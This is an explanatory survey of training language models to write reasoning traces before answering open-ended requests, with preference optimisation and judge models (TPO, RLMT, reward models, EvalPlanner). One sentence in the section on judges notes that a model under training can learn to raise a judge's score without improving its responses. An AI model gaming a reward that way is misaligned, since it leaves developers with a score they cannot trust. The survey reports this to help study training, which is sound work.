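# Preference optimisation over reasoning traces for open-ended tasks, using judge models

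## Reasoning traces, open-ended tasks and learning from preferences

Preference optimisation over reasoning traces trains a language model to write notes before it answers a user. Researchers call these notes a reasoning trace, a chain of thought or a thought, and the user normally sees only the response that follows. For each training prompt, the model makes several attempts, each consisting of a trace and a response. A second model, the judge, scores the responses. Training then makes the traces and responses from higher-scoring attempts more likely relative to those from lower-scoring ones.

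The method is for essays, advice, plans and other tasks that have many acceptable answers and no answer key. By 2024 there was good evidence that reasoning traces help with mathematics and formal logic, but much weaker evidence that they help with writing a poem or a meal plan.

### How a model writes, and what a trace adds

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, usually with some randomness, appends it and runs the model again on the longer sequence. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) describes this loop as autoregressive generation, in which each new token depends on all the earlier ones. Because of the randomness, the same prompt gives different outputs on different runs. Preference training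 needs these differences because it learns by comparing outputs.

A model fresh from pretraining continues text and does not reliably answer questions. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, prompts the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model writes George W. Bush, then continues with the governor of Florida, an executive order and scraps of web metadata. Tülu 3 405B, which has had further training, replies in two sentences and stops. Instruction tuning teaches a model the basic behaviour of answering. Developers collect prompts and good responses, then train the model to predict those responses token by token, with the same objective as in pretraining.

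An instruction-tuned model often starts its response at once, which limits how much computation it can use beforehand. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which pass every token through a fixed number of layers. *Thinking LLMs* (Wu, Lan and colleagues, 2024), which introduced one of the two methods covered below, points out that the computation available before the first word of the response therefore does not grow with the difficulty of the request. It proposes letting the model think in text first. Each token of the reasoning trace adds another pass through the network, and the model can read what it has already written.

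According to *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024), a transformer's depth limits how many computations it can carry out one after another without a trace, and T intermediate tokens raise that number to T. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) consider simple problems that a transformer provably cannot solve if it must answer immediately, such as deciding whether two points in a network are connected. They show that the gain from a trace depends heavily on its length. It is small if the number of steps grows only logarithmically with the length of the input, but steps that grow in proportion to the input add a clear new ability, under standard assumptions in complexity theory.

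These theorems concern what a network could compute with suitable weights, on problems with exact answers. They do not guarantee that training will find those weights, and they do not address whether planning makes an essay read better.

### Tasks with an answer key and tasks without one

On a verifiable task, a program can check the answer. Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025), in *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, write the check as a function that equals 1 when the response y matches the known answer y\* and 0 otherwise. For code, the check can be a set of tests. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards uses the result of the check as its training signal. Lambert summarises the procedure as repeatedly sampling several answers to each question and adjusting the model towards the correct ones.

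Nobody has to grade the trace in this scheme. The model first samples a trace z given the prompt x, then a response y given both:

$$\pi(z, y \mid x) = \pi(z \mid x)\,\pi(y \mid x, z)$$

Here π is the policy, the model in training. If a correct response earns a reward, training raises the probability of the whole output, including the trace that preceded the response. This rewards the trace only indirectly, so a muddled trace that happens to end in the right number gets the same credit as a sound one.

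Open-ended tasks offer no such check. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) illustrates what OpenAI's customers asked for with requests such as five ideas for regaining enthusiasm for a career, or a short story about a bear who befriends a seal at the beach. No program can score the bear story as correct or incorrect. Most prompts in the dataset were open-ended, with free generation making up 45.6% and brainstorming 11.2%, while classification, extraction and questions about a supplied text made up about 8% together. The figures are old and describe early users of a test interface, but they show how much of ordinary use cannot be checked against an answer key.

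Some tasks are only partly open-ended. A program can check a travel plan's dates and budget, but not whether anyone would enjoy the trip. Still, *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of scoring criteria for language models, classes the vast majority of real-world tasks as open-ended. Training models to reason on mathematics does not seem to be enough to prepare them for such tasks. Bhaskar and colleagues found that open models trained to reason on mathematics scored below standard instruction-tuned models on WildBench, a benchmark built from real users' requests.

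When a task has no direct check for whether a response is good, researchers usually use a judge model to score it. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) describes this as an attempt to fill a gap that remains for creative writing and brainstorming. However, a judge's score is an estimate of quality, and a model under training can learn to score higher without producing better responses.

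### Learning from human and AI preferences

Judges of this sort grew out of an older technique, reinforcement learning from human feedback. It relies on the fact that people can usually say which of two answers they prefer, even if they could not write a formula for a good answer.

Later work followed the method Ouyang and colleagues used to train InstructGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who wrote example responses for instruction tuning and then ranked several model outputs for the same prompt. The researchers used the rankings to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a score predicting what the contractors would prefer. They then used reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce responses with higher scores. The contractors preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the original GPT-3, which had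 more than a hundred times as many parameters. The researchers note that the scores represent the preferences of a particular group of labellers and researchers, not of people in general.

Instruction tuning, as Lambert explains, pushes the model towards specific tokens in an example that someone has written. Preference training works on whole responses and also teaches the model what to avoid, so it doesn't need an example answer to copy. This matters for reasoning traces because hardly anyone has written down the thoughts behind a good letter or poem. Preference training can do without them because it requires only a judgement of which result was better.

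Human labels are slow and expensive to collect, and from 2022 developers began to replace them with judgements from language models. *Constitutional AI* (2022) trained an assistant to be less harmful using a short list of written principles and no human labels for harm. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) compared human and AI feedback on summarisation and on helpful and harmless dialogue, and found comparable performance. AI feedback beat a supervised baseline even when the labelling model was no larger than the model being trained.

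Training with a judge model replaces $P_{\text{human}}(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)$, the probability that a person prefers response $y_1$ to response $y_2$ for prompt $x$, with the judge's estimate, $P_{\text{AI}}(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)$. A statistical review that shares its main title with Lambert's book, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), raises concerns about how closely the judge's preferences match human judgement and how the judge's biases affect the model trained on them.

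Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model directly on pairs of better and worse outputs, without a reinforcement learning stage. The pairs can come from people or a judge model.

### From prompted traces to trained ones

Reasoning traces began as a prompting trick. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, put a handful of worked examples before a question. In one problem, a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. The model outputs 27 when the examples contain only answers, but when they include the intermediate steps, it writes out the subtraction and addition and reaches the correct answer, 9. Including the steps more than doubled the accuracy of the largest GPT and PaLM models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

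Wei and colleagues also tried to find out why reasoning traces help. When they had the model print a row of dots before its answer, so that it produced extra tokens without any reasoning, it did about as well as with no trace. Putting the reasoning after the answer did not help either. For these models, extra computation was not enough by itself, because the content of the steps mattered and the steps had to come before the answer.

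Prompting does not change the model's weights. In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) changed them by training a model on its own traces. GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, wrote a rationale and an answer for each question in a dataset. The researchers kept the rationales that ended in the correct answer, fine-tuned the original model on them, and repeated the cycle with the improved model. When the model answered incorrectly, they gave it the correct answer as a hint, asked for a rationale leading to it, and trained on that rationale with the hint removed. The resulting model scored 72.5% on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, compared with 73.0% for a fine-tuned model thirty times larger.

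STaR assumes, as the later methods do, that a rationale that leads to a good answer is probably a better rationale. When the model gets an answer wrong, STaR asks for a new attempt but doesn't train on the wrong one. In *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024) trained on wrong attempts too. They had Llama-2-70B-Chat write 30 solutions to each GSM8K training problem, paired solutions that reached the known answer with solutions that missed it, and trained the model on the pairs with a modified form of DPO. Accuracy rose from 55.6% to 73.1% after one round and 81.6% after four.

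Fine-tuning on correct solutions alone, which amounts to one round of STaR, reached 65.2%. Wrong solutions therefore seem to carry useful information, but the form of the loss also mattered, since standard DPO on the same pairs reached only 61.8%. Pang and colleagues had gold answers for every training problem, but they noted that a more general reward model could replace the answer check, and moving from mathematics to open-ended tasks means making that substitution.

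There was good reason to doubt that reasoning traces would help with open-ended tasks. In *To CoT or not to CoT?*, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) searched the papers of three 2024 conferences and found 110 that compared chain-of-thought prompting with direct answering, in 1,218 comparisons. Chain-of-thought prompting produced average gains of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. Across all other categories, average performance was 56.8 with a chain of thought and 56.1 without. The researchers did not count this difference as a success, because the traces also required more computation.

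Sprague and colleagues found the same pattern in their own experiments, which covered 20 datasets and 14 models. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, as much as 95% of the gain from reasoning came from questions where an equals sign appeared in the question or the output. They explain the pattern by separating planning from execution. On the mathematics and logic problems they analysed, writing down a plan did little by itself. Most of the benefit came from doing calculations step by step and tracking the results, and commonsense questions involve few calculations.

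This is weaker evidence against traces for essays and advice than the headline result suggests, because most of the datasets were multiple choice or short answer. The one clear exception was BiGGen Bench, which asks for free-form responses. There the researchers told the model to plan before responding and passed only the response to a judge, almost exactly the arrangement that preference training would later use, and they saw a mild improvement. The study also tested only models that were prompted to reason. None had been trained on which plans led to better responses, and the paper recommends moving beyond prompting, for example to models more heavily fine-tuned for chains of thought.

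### The two main studies

Thought Preference Optimization (TPO) takes up that suggestion. Wu, Lan and colleagues at Meta, the University of California, Berkeley, and New York University released the method in October 2024 and published it at the machine learning conference ICML in 2025. Three of the six had also worked on Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an instruction-tuned model with 8 billion parameters, and used no human-written thoughts. They asked the model to think before responding, had a judge score only the responses, not the thoughts, and applied DPO to the full outputs, including the thoughts, for up to four rounds. "TPO" also stands for unrelated methods, including test-time preference optimisation, which adjusts a model's outputs while it is answering without changing its weights.

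One of the paper's sample prompts, a request for a poem in the style of Neruda, illustrates the training loop. The model is told to write its thought process first and its response second, and it produces eight different outputs. In one trace, it might note that Neruda is passionate and sensual, pick love or politics as a theme and plan some mystery, while in another it might write almost nothing. Software splits each output at a fixed phrase, and the judge scores the eight poems without seeing their traces. The best-scoring poem and its trace are rejoined to form the chosen output, and the worst-scoring poem and its trace form the rejected one. DPO then trains the model on this pair and thousands of others, shifting it towards the chosen outputs and away from the rejected ones. The updated model starts the next round on new prompts, so that round compares its own improved traces.

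In the second study, released in September 2025 and since revised, Bhaskar and colleagues present a method they call RL with Model-rewarded Thinking (RLMT). The model writes a reasoning trace before its response, as in training on verifiable tasks, and a reward model scores the response, as in reinforcement learning from human feedback. Training maximises the expected score r(x, y). They used base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B. Across 40 training runs, they compared DPO, on pairs sampled from the model being trained, with two online reinforcement learning algorithms, PPO and GRPO. GRPO gave the best results, so much of the study's evidence is about trained traces in general, and only part of it is about DPO.

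Wu and colleagues used a prompt to get the first traces, whereas Bhaskar and colleagues usually began with supervised training on about 6,000 examples from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. They could not access Gemini's actual reasoning, so they asked it to write a simulated trace before each response. In other runs they skipped the supervised training and trained the base models directly.

Both teams also trained a direct-response baseline with the same judge and prompts but no trace. This control separates the effect of the trace from that of preference training, which a comparison with the untrained model would not do. Both teams report that the models that write traces score higher than these baselines on chat benchmarks.

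## Generating candidate reasoning traces

Before preference training, the model has to write traces to compare. The simplest method is to ask for a trace in the prompt, as TPO does.

### Thought prompts

*Thinking LLMs* describes two prompts, each placed before the user's request. Both ask for a "comprehensive and detailed" response. The generic prompt leaves the content of the thoughts to the model, which can write them after "Here is my thought process:" and must start its response after "Here is my response:". The specific prompt requires the model to draft a response and evaluate it, then write a short tag and the final response.

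The fixed phrase or tag is the marker at which software splits the trace z from the response y, using simple string matching.

One of the paper's examples of the draft-and-evaluate format is a question about the smallest dog breed. The model lists a few toy breeds and drafts an answer naming the Chihuahua. It then writes that it isn't certain and could add interesting facts, and produces a livelier final response. The revision also introduces a mistake. The draft gives the breed's height as 15 to 23 cm, while the final response presents 25 cm as remarkably small.

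The specific prompt gives researchers more control over the traces, but they have to know in advance what kind of thinking helps. It also produces longer traces, which averaged 2,193 characters before any training, compared with 799 for the generic prompt.

### Sampling several attempts

For each request, Wu and colleagues sampled eight outputs at a temperature of 0.8 and a top-p of 0.95. Temperature controls how strongly sampling favours the likelier tokens. If the model gives token i a probability $p_i$, sampling at temperature T uses

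$$p_i^{(T)} = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities as they are, and lower values shift probability towards the likelier tokens. At 0.8, two possible tokens with probabilities of 60% and 40% shift to about 62% and 38%. Top-p sampling keeps only the smallest set of top-ranked tokens whose probabilities add up to at least 95%. The eight outputs still differ enough to compare, but the model can't pick one of the very unlikely tokens that spoil a text.

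Each round of TPO used eight outputs for each of 5,000 new prompts, for a total of 40,000. Bhaskar and colleagues also sampled eight outputs per prompt for their DPO runs, using 7,560 prompts and a temperature of 0.7.

Each trace is paired with only one response, so a good trace can lose to a worse one because the model happened to write a weak response from it. Sampling several responses per trace would give a better estimate of the trace's quality, but it would multiply the compute needed for sampling and judging.

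### Format failures

If a model leaves out the marker, software can't separate the trace from the response, and the judge has nothing to score. In some outputs the model keeps drafting and evaluating and never reaches a final response. Wu and colleagues found that the rate of parse errors fluctuated during training and was sometimes hard to control. A likely reason is that preference pairs in which both outputs contain the marker don't specifically train the model to keep it.

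One remedy for unparseable outputs was to add them to the training data as rejected examples. They typically made up no more than 10% of the data in each round, though the specific prompt was much harder to control. These examples train only the format, because no judge has compared the quality of the responses.

During evaluation, the researchers sampled again when an output failed to parse. This is reasonable for a benchmark, but the win rates apply to the model with retries, and in a product each retry would add to the user's wait.

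### The loss from untrained thinking

Prompting these models to write a reasoning trace makes them worse at chat until they are trained to use one. AlpacaEval uses a judge model to compare responses to 805 user prompts with reference responses from GPT-4. Llama-3-8B-Instruct had a length-controlled win rate of 24.9% when it answered directly and 17.3% with the generic thought prompt.

Bhaskar and colleagues ran a similar test on a much larger model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, to check whether thinking alone, without any training, could explain their results. They told it to plan inside a pair of tags before responding, and its AlpacaEval win rate fell from 42.0% to 21.8%. The two teams used different judges and prompts, so the two drops aren't directly comparable in size, but the larger model also did worse when told to plan first.

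| Model and type of thought prompt | Benchmark | Direct response | With a trace |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, generic | AlpacaEval | 24.9 | 17.3 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, specific | AlpacaEval | 24.9 | 16.4 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, generic | Arena-Hard | 20.6 | 14.1 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, specific | Arena-Hard | 20.6 | 12.4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, plan in tags | AlpacaEval | 42.0 | 21.8 |
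| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, plan in tags | WildBench | 16.3 | −14.5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, plan in tags | Creative Writing v3 | 59.4 | 54.8 |

Arena-Hard is another benchmark in which a judge model evaluates responses to a set of user requests. WildBench scores range from −100 to 100, and the other scores in the table range from 0 to 100.

*Thinking LLMs* attributes the loss to instruction tuning, which has heavily optimised these models to respond directly. Output lengths fit this explanation. On the training prompts, direct responses averaged 2,878 characters. With the generic prompt, responses averaged only 1,717 characters, and even the trace and response together were shorter than a direct response. The model seems to have treated the trace as part of its answer and shortened the response accordingly.

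Short responses can't be the whole problem, though, because one round of training raised the AlpacaEval win rate to 32.7% even as responses became slightly shorter, at 1,638 characters. On GSM8K, the generic prompt lowered the untrained model's accuracy by only about two points, from 79.2% to 77.1%. Llama-3-8B-Instruct already writes out its working on such problems, so a trace departs less from what it learned.

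Reasoning before answering can also make models follow the user's instructions less well. *When Thinking Fails* (2025) found this effect in tests of 15 models on instructions such as a minimum word count. After reasoning, the models paid less attention to the constraints while writing their responses. *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (2025) found that longer traces could reduce compliance, probably because they put more text between the instruction and the answer. Repeating the constraint at the end of the trace improved compliance but modestly reduced problem-solving accuracy.

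Training on traces may not fix this second problem, because both studies included models trained to reason. *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (2026) warned that overall accuracy can hide the fact that models follow particular constraints less well in their thinking modes.

Thought prompts don't always make responses worse. Sprague and colleagues saw a mild improvement on BiGGen Bench when they told models to plan first. But TPO's first round starts from a model that does worse with the thought prompt, so training has to reverse that decline before the traces can show a benefit.

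### Starting with another model's traces

Supervised training can teach a model the format before preference training begins. For this warm start, Bhaskar and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash write simulated traces for 6,003 prompts from the Tülu 3 instruction-tuning data, and told it not to mention the request for a planning phase in the traces. Otherwise, the smaller model they were training could have learned to refer to an instruction that its users never gave. They then fine-tuned the smaller model on these examples for two epochs, or two passes through the data.

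The direct-response baselines were trained on the same responses with the traces removed. The table gives the average score across WildBench, AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard after the warm start, before any preference training.

| Starting model | Warm start without traces | Warm start with traces |
|---|---:|---:|
| Llama-3.1-8B (base) | 7.1 | 11.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B (base) | 12.0 | 18.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 18.5 | 19.4 |
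| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 17.1 | 21.1 |

The models with traces were already ahead in all four cases, so a few thousand examples were enough to avoid the initial performance loss seen with TPO. But Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct averaged 23.1 before the warm start, higher than either fine-tuned version.

This kind of warm start also makes it harder to establish where a model's planning comes from. Bhaskar and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell how much of the final improvement comes from amplifying abilities the model already had and how much from new ones it learned during the warm start or reinforcement learning. Because Gemini 2.5 Flash does its own hidden reasoning, it may also have settled on a response before it wrote the simulated plan.

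The researchers repeated part of the experiment with examples from GPT-4.1-mini to check whether their results depended on using Gemini as the teacher. After reinforcement learning, Llama-3.1-8B reached a chat average of 36.7 with traces and 33.2 without them. With the Gemini examples, the averages were 35.4 and 32.1. The advantage of traces therefore doesn't depend on Gemini, although both versions rely on a capable outside model.

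Reasoning traces can be generated without an outside teacher with hidden reasoning. In *BOLT*, Pang et al. (2025) wrote ten worked examples of long traces and put them in the prompt of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. The same model did badly when Bhaskar and colleagues simply told it to plan. Pang et al. used the resulting traces to fine-tune models with 7, 8 and 70 billion parameters, then continued with online training. This needs a little human writing, but much less than a dataset of human thoughts would.

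### Starting with a base model

A base model has not been trained to answer directly, but the prompt still has to set up a document in which a plan naturally comes next. Bhaskar and colleagues used a short description of a conversation in which an assistant plans a response and then provides it, with tags around each part. They call this the "Zero" setting, after DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model trained without the usual supervised stage.

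Asking an untuned model for a trace barely changed its chat scores. Llama-3.1-8B averaged −28.4 with a direct-response template and −28.7 with a planning template, and Qwen2.5-7B averaged −19.8 and −20.8. This is weak support for the idea that instruction tuning creates the initial loss, because both base models scored so badly on chat that they had little room to get worse. Llama had some room on MMLU-Redux, a cleaned-up test of general knowledge, and there the planning template reduced its score from 36.6 to 26.5.

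The low starting point matters most for methods based on DPO. If a base model writes eight poor responses, the best of them is still a weak example for DPO to learn from. When Bhaskar and colleagues applied TPO to Llama-3.1-8B, it reached a chat average of 27.0 after a warm start and −4.6 without one. Their own method, which uses online reinforcement learning, reached 35.4 with the warm start and 15.6 without it.

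### Writing traces backwards from a good response

Good essays and stories are plentiful, so another option is to start with a finished response and construct a trace that could have led to it. STaR did something similar by giving the model the correct answer as a hint.

Wang, Que and colleagues (2025), in *Reverse-Engineered Reasoning for Open-Ended Generation*, applied the idea to writing. They collected stories from an online writing forum, out-of-copyright books and public datasets of instructions. For the books, GPT-4o wrote requests that the opening paragraphs might have answered. They then searched for the trace z that made the known response y least surprising to a language model. To measure surprise, let

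$$\ell(y \mid c) = \frac{1}{|y|}\log_2 P(y \mid c)$$

be the average log-probability per token of y in context c. The search minimises the perplexity of the response:

$$\text{PPL}(y \mid x, z) = 2^{-\ell(y \mid x, z)}$$

Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct first writes a rough plan. It then proposes more detailed versions of one segment at a time, given the prompt and the finished response. Software inserts each version into the trace, computes the perplexity of the response and keeps the version that gives the lowest perplexity. The original segment is also a candidate, so a step can't increase the perplexity. The search ends when the perplexity reaches a target or the number of steps reaches a limit.

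The result was 20,000 traces. Wang and colleagues discarded traces that repeated the same phrases too often and those whose thinking continued into the last tenth of the text, because these could teach a model to loop. They then fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model on the remaining traces, mixed with public reasoning traces on mathematics, code and science.

The search seems to have produced better training data than the rough plans did. The model scored 91.3 on LongBench-Write, a test of very long texts, but 83.2 when trained with the unrefined plans. Removing all the new data lowered the score to 82.9, but this removed the good responses as well as their traces. The published comparisons don't include a model trained on the same responses without traces, so they don't show how much traces help overall.

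Backward writing has a specific weakness. The trace comes from the distribution P(z | x, y), in which the response is known, but the trained model will have to write from P(z | x), in which it isn't. A trace written in full view of the answer may justify that answer without containing the search needed to find it. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, measure this dependence in three ways. Lexical anchoring is the share of the response's distinctive words that turn up in the trace. Trajectory anchoring is the average amount by which seeing the response reduces the model's uncertainty about each next token of the trace. Probabilistic anchoring measures how much easier the trace makes it to predict the response:

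$$A_{\text{prob}} = \frac{\ell(y \mid x, z) - \ell(y \mid x)}{-\ell(y \mid x)}$$

with values limited to the range from 0 to 1. For a given prompt and response, lower perplexity means higher probabilistic anchoring, at least until the score reaches its limit. So Wang and colleagues select for the very quantity that Peng and colleagues treat as a warning sign. Both can be partly right, since a useful plan should make a good response more likely, but so would a trace that simply contained the response. Wang and colleagues designed their prompts to discourage copying.

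Such instructions may not be enough. Peng and colleagues told a model to reason without revealing the answer until the end. On their scale, lexical anchoring fell slightly, from 41.9 to 40.2, but trajectory anchoring rose from 47.5 to 52.5. They suggest that the model has to keep track of the answer to avoid it. Trajectory anchoring fell to 33.3 when they had the model first write a skeleton of abstract steps, such as planning, inference and backtracking, and then fill it in.

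On Arena-Hard, Qwen3-8B scored 50.8 after training on ordinary backward traces, 56.3 with skeletons and 59.5 when the skeletons came from a specially trained teacher. Its score on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition fell from 70.0 to 33.3 after training on ordinary backward traces. The training data had little mathematics of that difficulty, so backward writing is probably not the only cause.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran a cleaner test in *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models*. They had Qwen3-8B solve the same 935 mathematics problems with and without the answer in the prompt, kept only correct solutions and trained a copy of the model on each set. On the MATH-500 benchmark, the copy trained on solutions written without the answer scored 95.1%, about the same as the original model, while the copy trained on solutions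 written with the answer scored 78.9%.

The wording of the instruction caused most of the loss. Lee and colleagues recovered about two-thirds of it by keeping the answer visible but requiring the model to derive it before stating it, and more neutral instructions brought the model to within about a point of the 95.1%. *One Student, Many Teachers* (2026) offers another sign that models rationalise. Teacher models shown a wrong answer in the prompt in place of the correct one ended up with that wrong answer four to five times as often as teachers that were not shown it.

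These results don't transfer directly to essays and advice. Lee and colleagues found a penalty on tasks that require a derivation, but not on multiple-choice tests of knowledge and science. Peng and colleagues think the penalty is milder on open-ended tasks, because a judge can accept a response that differs from the original. TPO avoids the problem by sampling the trace before the response. A smaller test by Peng and colleagues provides some evidence for that order. Choosing the best of three forward attempts from a strong model led to an Arena-Hard score of 46.7, against 44.0 for ordinary backward traces. The skeleton method scored 48.2, higher than both.

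### The choice of training prompts

The prompts in the training set also affect what a model learns from its traces. Bhaskar and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B with traces and online reinforcement learning on three sets of prompts: WildChat-IF, which consists of real conversations with chatbots; UltraFeedback, a popular dataset for preference training; and a random sample of the Tülu 3 data.

| Training prompts | Chat average | Creative Writing v3 | PopQA | MMLU-Redux |
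|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| WildChat-IF | 35.4 | 80.9 | 30.3 | 61.7 |
| UltraFeedback | 32.2 | 78.0 | 33.3 | 50.7 |
| Random Tülu 3 sample | 25.5 | 76.4 | 31.0 | 59.5 |

The researchers attribute the weaker results to the relative simplicity of the UltraFeedback prompts and to the many mathematics problems and attempts to bypass safety rules in the Tülu 3 sample. A simple request leaves little for a plan to improve. UltraFeedback led on PopQA, a test of factual recall. Part of WildChat-IF's advantage elsewhere may come from a closer match between training and testing, because its real conversations resemble the requests in WildBench.

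The amount of data mattered less. The chat average was 32.1 with 2,000 WildChat-IF prompts, about the same as with UltraFeedback, and 33.8 with 4,000.

Wu and colleagues saw little difference between UltraFeedback and synthetic instructions written by Llama-2-70B-Chat. After four rounds with the generic thought prompt and the same judge, TPO's AlpacaEval win rate was 50.2% with UltraFeedback and 51.1% with the synthetic set. They didn't try a prompt set like WildChat-IF. Bhaskar and colleagues' comparison has no direct-response baselines for the other two prompt sets, so it can't show whether harder, more conversational prompts help traces in particular or would improve any model trained with the same judge.

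## Scoring candidates with a judge and forming preference pairs

The next step is to score the eight responses to each prompt and form a preference pair from them. The judge can be a fairly small model that returns a number, or a large one that writes a comparison before giving its verdict.

### Reward models

To build a reward model, developers usually take a language model, add a layer that outputs a single score, and train it on pairs of responses in which someone has marked the better one. The usual training objective is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical formula that also serves to rank players from the results of their games:

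$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-u}}$$

Here r is the score, and training adjusts it so that the formula gives a high probability to the preferences in the data. If one response scores 1.1 more than another, the formula gives it a 75% chance of being the preferred one. The formula depends only on the difference between scores, so a score of 0.7 means nothing by itself, and scores from two different reward models aren't comparable.

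Both main studies rely on judges of this kind. Wu and colleagues got their best results with ArmoRM, which has 8 billion parameters, and Bhaskar and colleagues mostly used a version of Skywork-Reward built on Llama-3.1-8B. Such a model needs little compute because it processes each response once and generates no text. But its scores come without explanations, so a researcher who disagrees with a ranking can't see what went wrong.

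Scoring responses one at a time may also become less informative as the policy improves. In *ArenaRL*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked at scores for travel plans and research reports during reinforcement learning. As the model's attempts became more alike, their scores bunched together, for example between 0.8 and 0.9 out of 1. Repeated scores of the same attempt varied about as much as scores of different attempts, so much of the training signal was noise.

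Their judge was a general language model that wrote out a score, and such scores can change between runs. A reward model such as ArmoRM normally returns the same number every time. It can still rank two responses of similar quality in the wrong order, and repeated scoring won't reveal the mistake.

### Judges that compare responses in writing

The other judge in *Thinking LLMs* is the Self-Taught Evaluator, a 70-billion-parameter model that compares two responses at a time. It is prompted to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, and to ignore the responses' length and order. It writes a short explanation and ends with a fixed, machine-readable label for the better response, A or B.

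Wang, Kulikov and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Taught Evaluators*, trained this judge without human preference labels. They started with Llama-3-70B-Instruct and 20,582 requests from real chatbot conversations. Another model, Mixtral, answered each request, then wrote a closely related but different request and answered that as well as it could. For example, a request for a week of vegetarian dinners might become one for a week of packed lunches. The second answer may be well written, but it answers the wrong question, so the researchers could label it the worse response to the original request.

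The judge then wrote 15 evaluations of each pair. The researchers kept one evaluation that reached the right verdict, or dropped the pair if none did, and fine-tuned the model on the evaluations they kept. They repeated the cycle with the improved judge. After five rounds, accuracy on RewardBench, where a judge picks the better of two responses, rose from 75.4% to 88.3%. The same base model reached 85.6% when trained on human-labelled data instead.

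The improvement was much smaller on MT-Bench, which measures how often a judge agrees with people about chatbot responses. The agreement rate rose from 77.8% to 78.9%, about the same as GPT-4's. The training pairs may be part of the reason. They teach a judge to notice when a response misses the point of a request, but eight attempts by one model at the same poem usually differ in subtler ways.

### Training judges to reason

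If a dataset records which of two responses is better, a program can check a judge's verdict against that record, even when the task itself has no reference answer. This lets researchers train a judge's reasoning the way *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* trained reasoning on mathematics. The judge writes several evaluations of the same pair, and DPO trains it to favour those that reach the recorded verdict over those that don't.

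*Beyond Scalar Reward Model* (2024) used this approach to train a judge called Con-J. For each pair of candidates, it matched every correct judgement with every incorrect one, and it added a small supervised term to the loss to reinforce the correct judgements. The approach can't form preference pairs when the sampled judgements are all correct or all incorrect.

*Learning to Plan & Reason for Evaluation with Thinking-LLM-as-a-Judge* (Saha, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents EvalPlanner, a judge that writes a plan for evaluating responses to a request before it sees them. It then reads both responses, follows the plan and gives a verdict. In one of the paper's examples, a user wants only the name and type of a restaurant. The plan includes a check for information that the user didn't ask for, and the judge marks down the response that adds the location and price.

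For each pair of responses, the researchers sampled five plans and eight evaluations per plan, four for each order of the responses. They used evaluations with the right verdict as chosen outputs and those with the wrong verdict as rejected outputs. In the paper's formula, both evaluations in a preference pair follow the same plan but carry it out differently, so the judge learns more about applying criteria than about choosing them. The researchers first trained the judge with supervised learning on correct evaluations, then ran two rounds of DPO.

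A smaller version of the experiment, with 2,500 mathematics problems, separates the effects of these steps. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct started at 84.0% on RewardBench. Training it to give only verdicts raised its score to 86.2%, while supervised training with reasoning raised it to 86.8%. Adding DPO brought it to 90.5%. Learning to copy correct reasoning therefore added little beyond verdict-only training, and most of the improvement came from DPO, which contrasts correct reasoning with incorrect reasoning.

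The full EvalPlanner reached 93.9%. A single round of DPO on all 22,000 pairs gave 92.5%, so it helped to generate the later pairs with the improved judge. However, the judge is far from reliable on harder material. On JudgeBench, which contains pairs about knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code, the better of two versions picked the right response in both presentation orders only 56.6% of the time.

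*Think-J* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2025) builds pairs even when the judge's own attempts are all right or all wrong. It trains a second model, a critic, to write reasoning for a given verdict. If the judge is right, the critic argues for the wrong verdict, and its output becomes the rejected example. If the judge is wrong, the critic argues for the correct verdict, and its output becomes the chosen example. This guarantees that each pair has one right and one wrong verdict, but the critic reasons backwards from a known answer, which carries the same risk of rationalisation as the backward-written traces described earlier.

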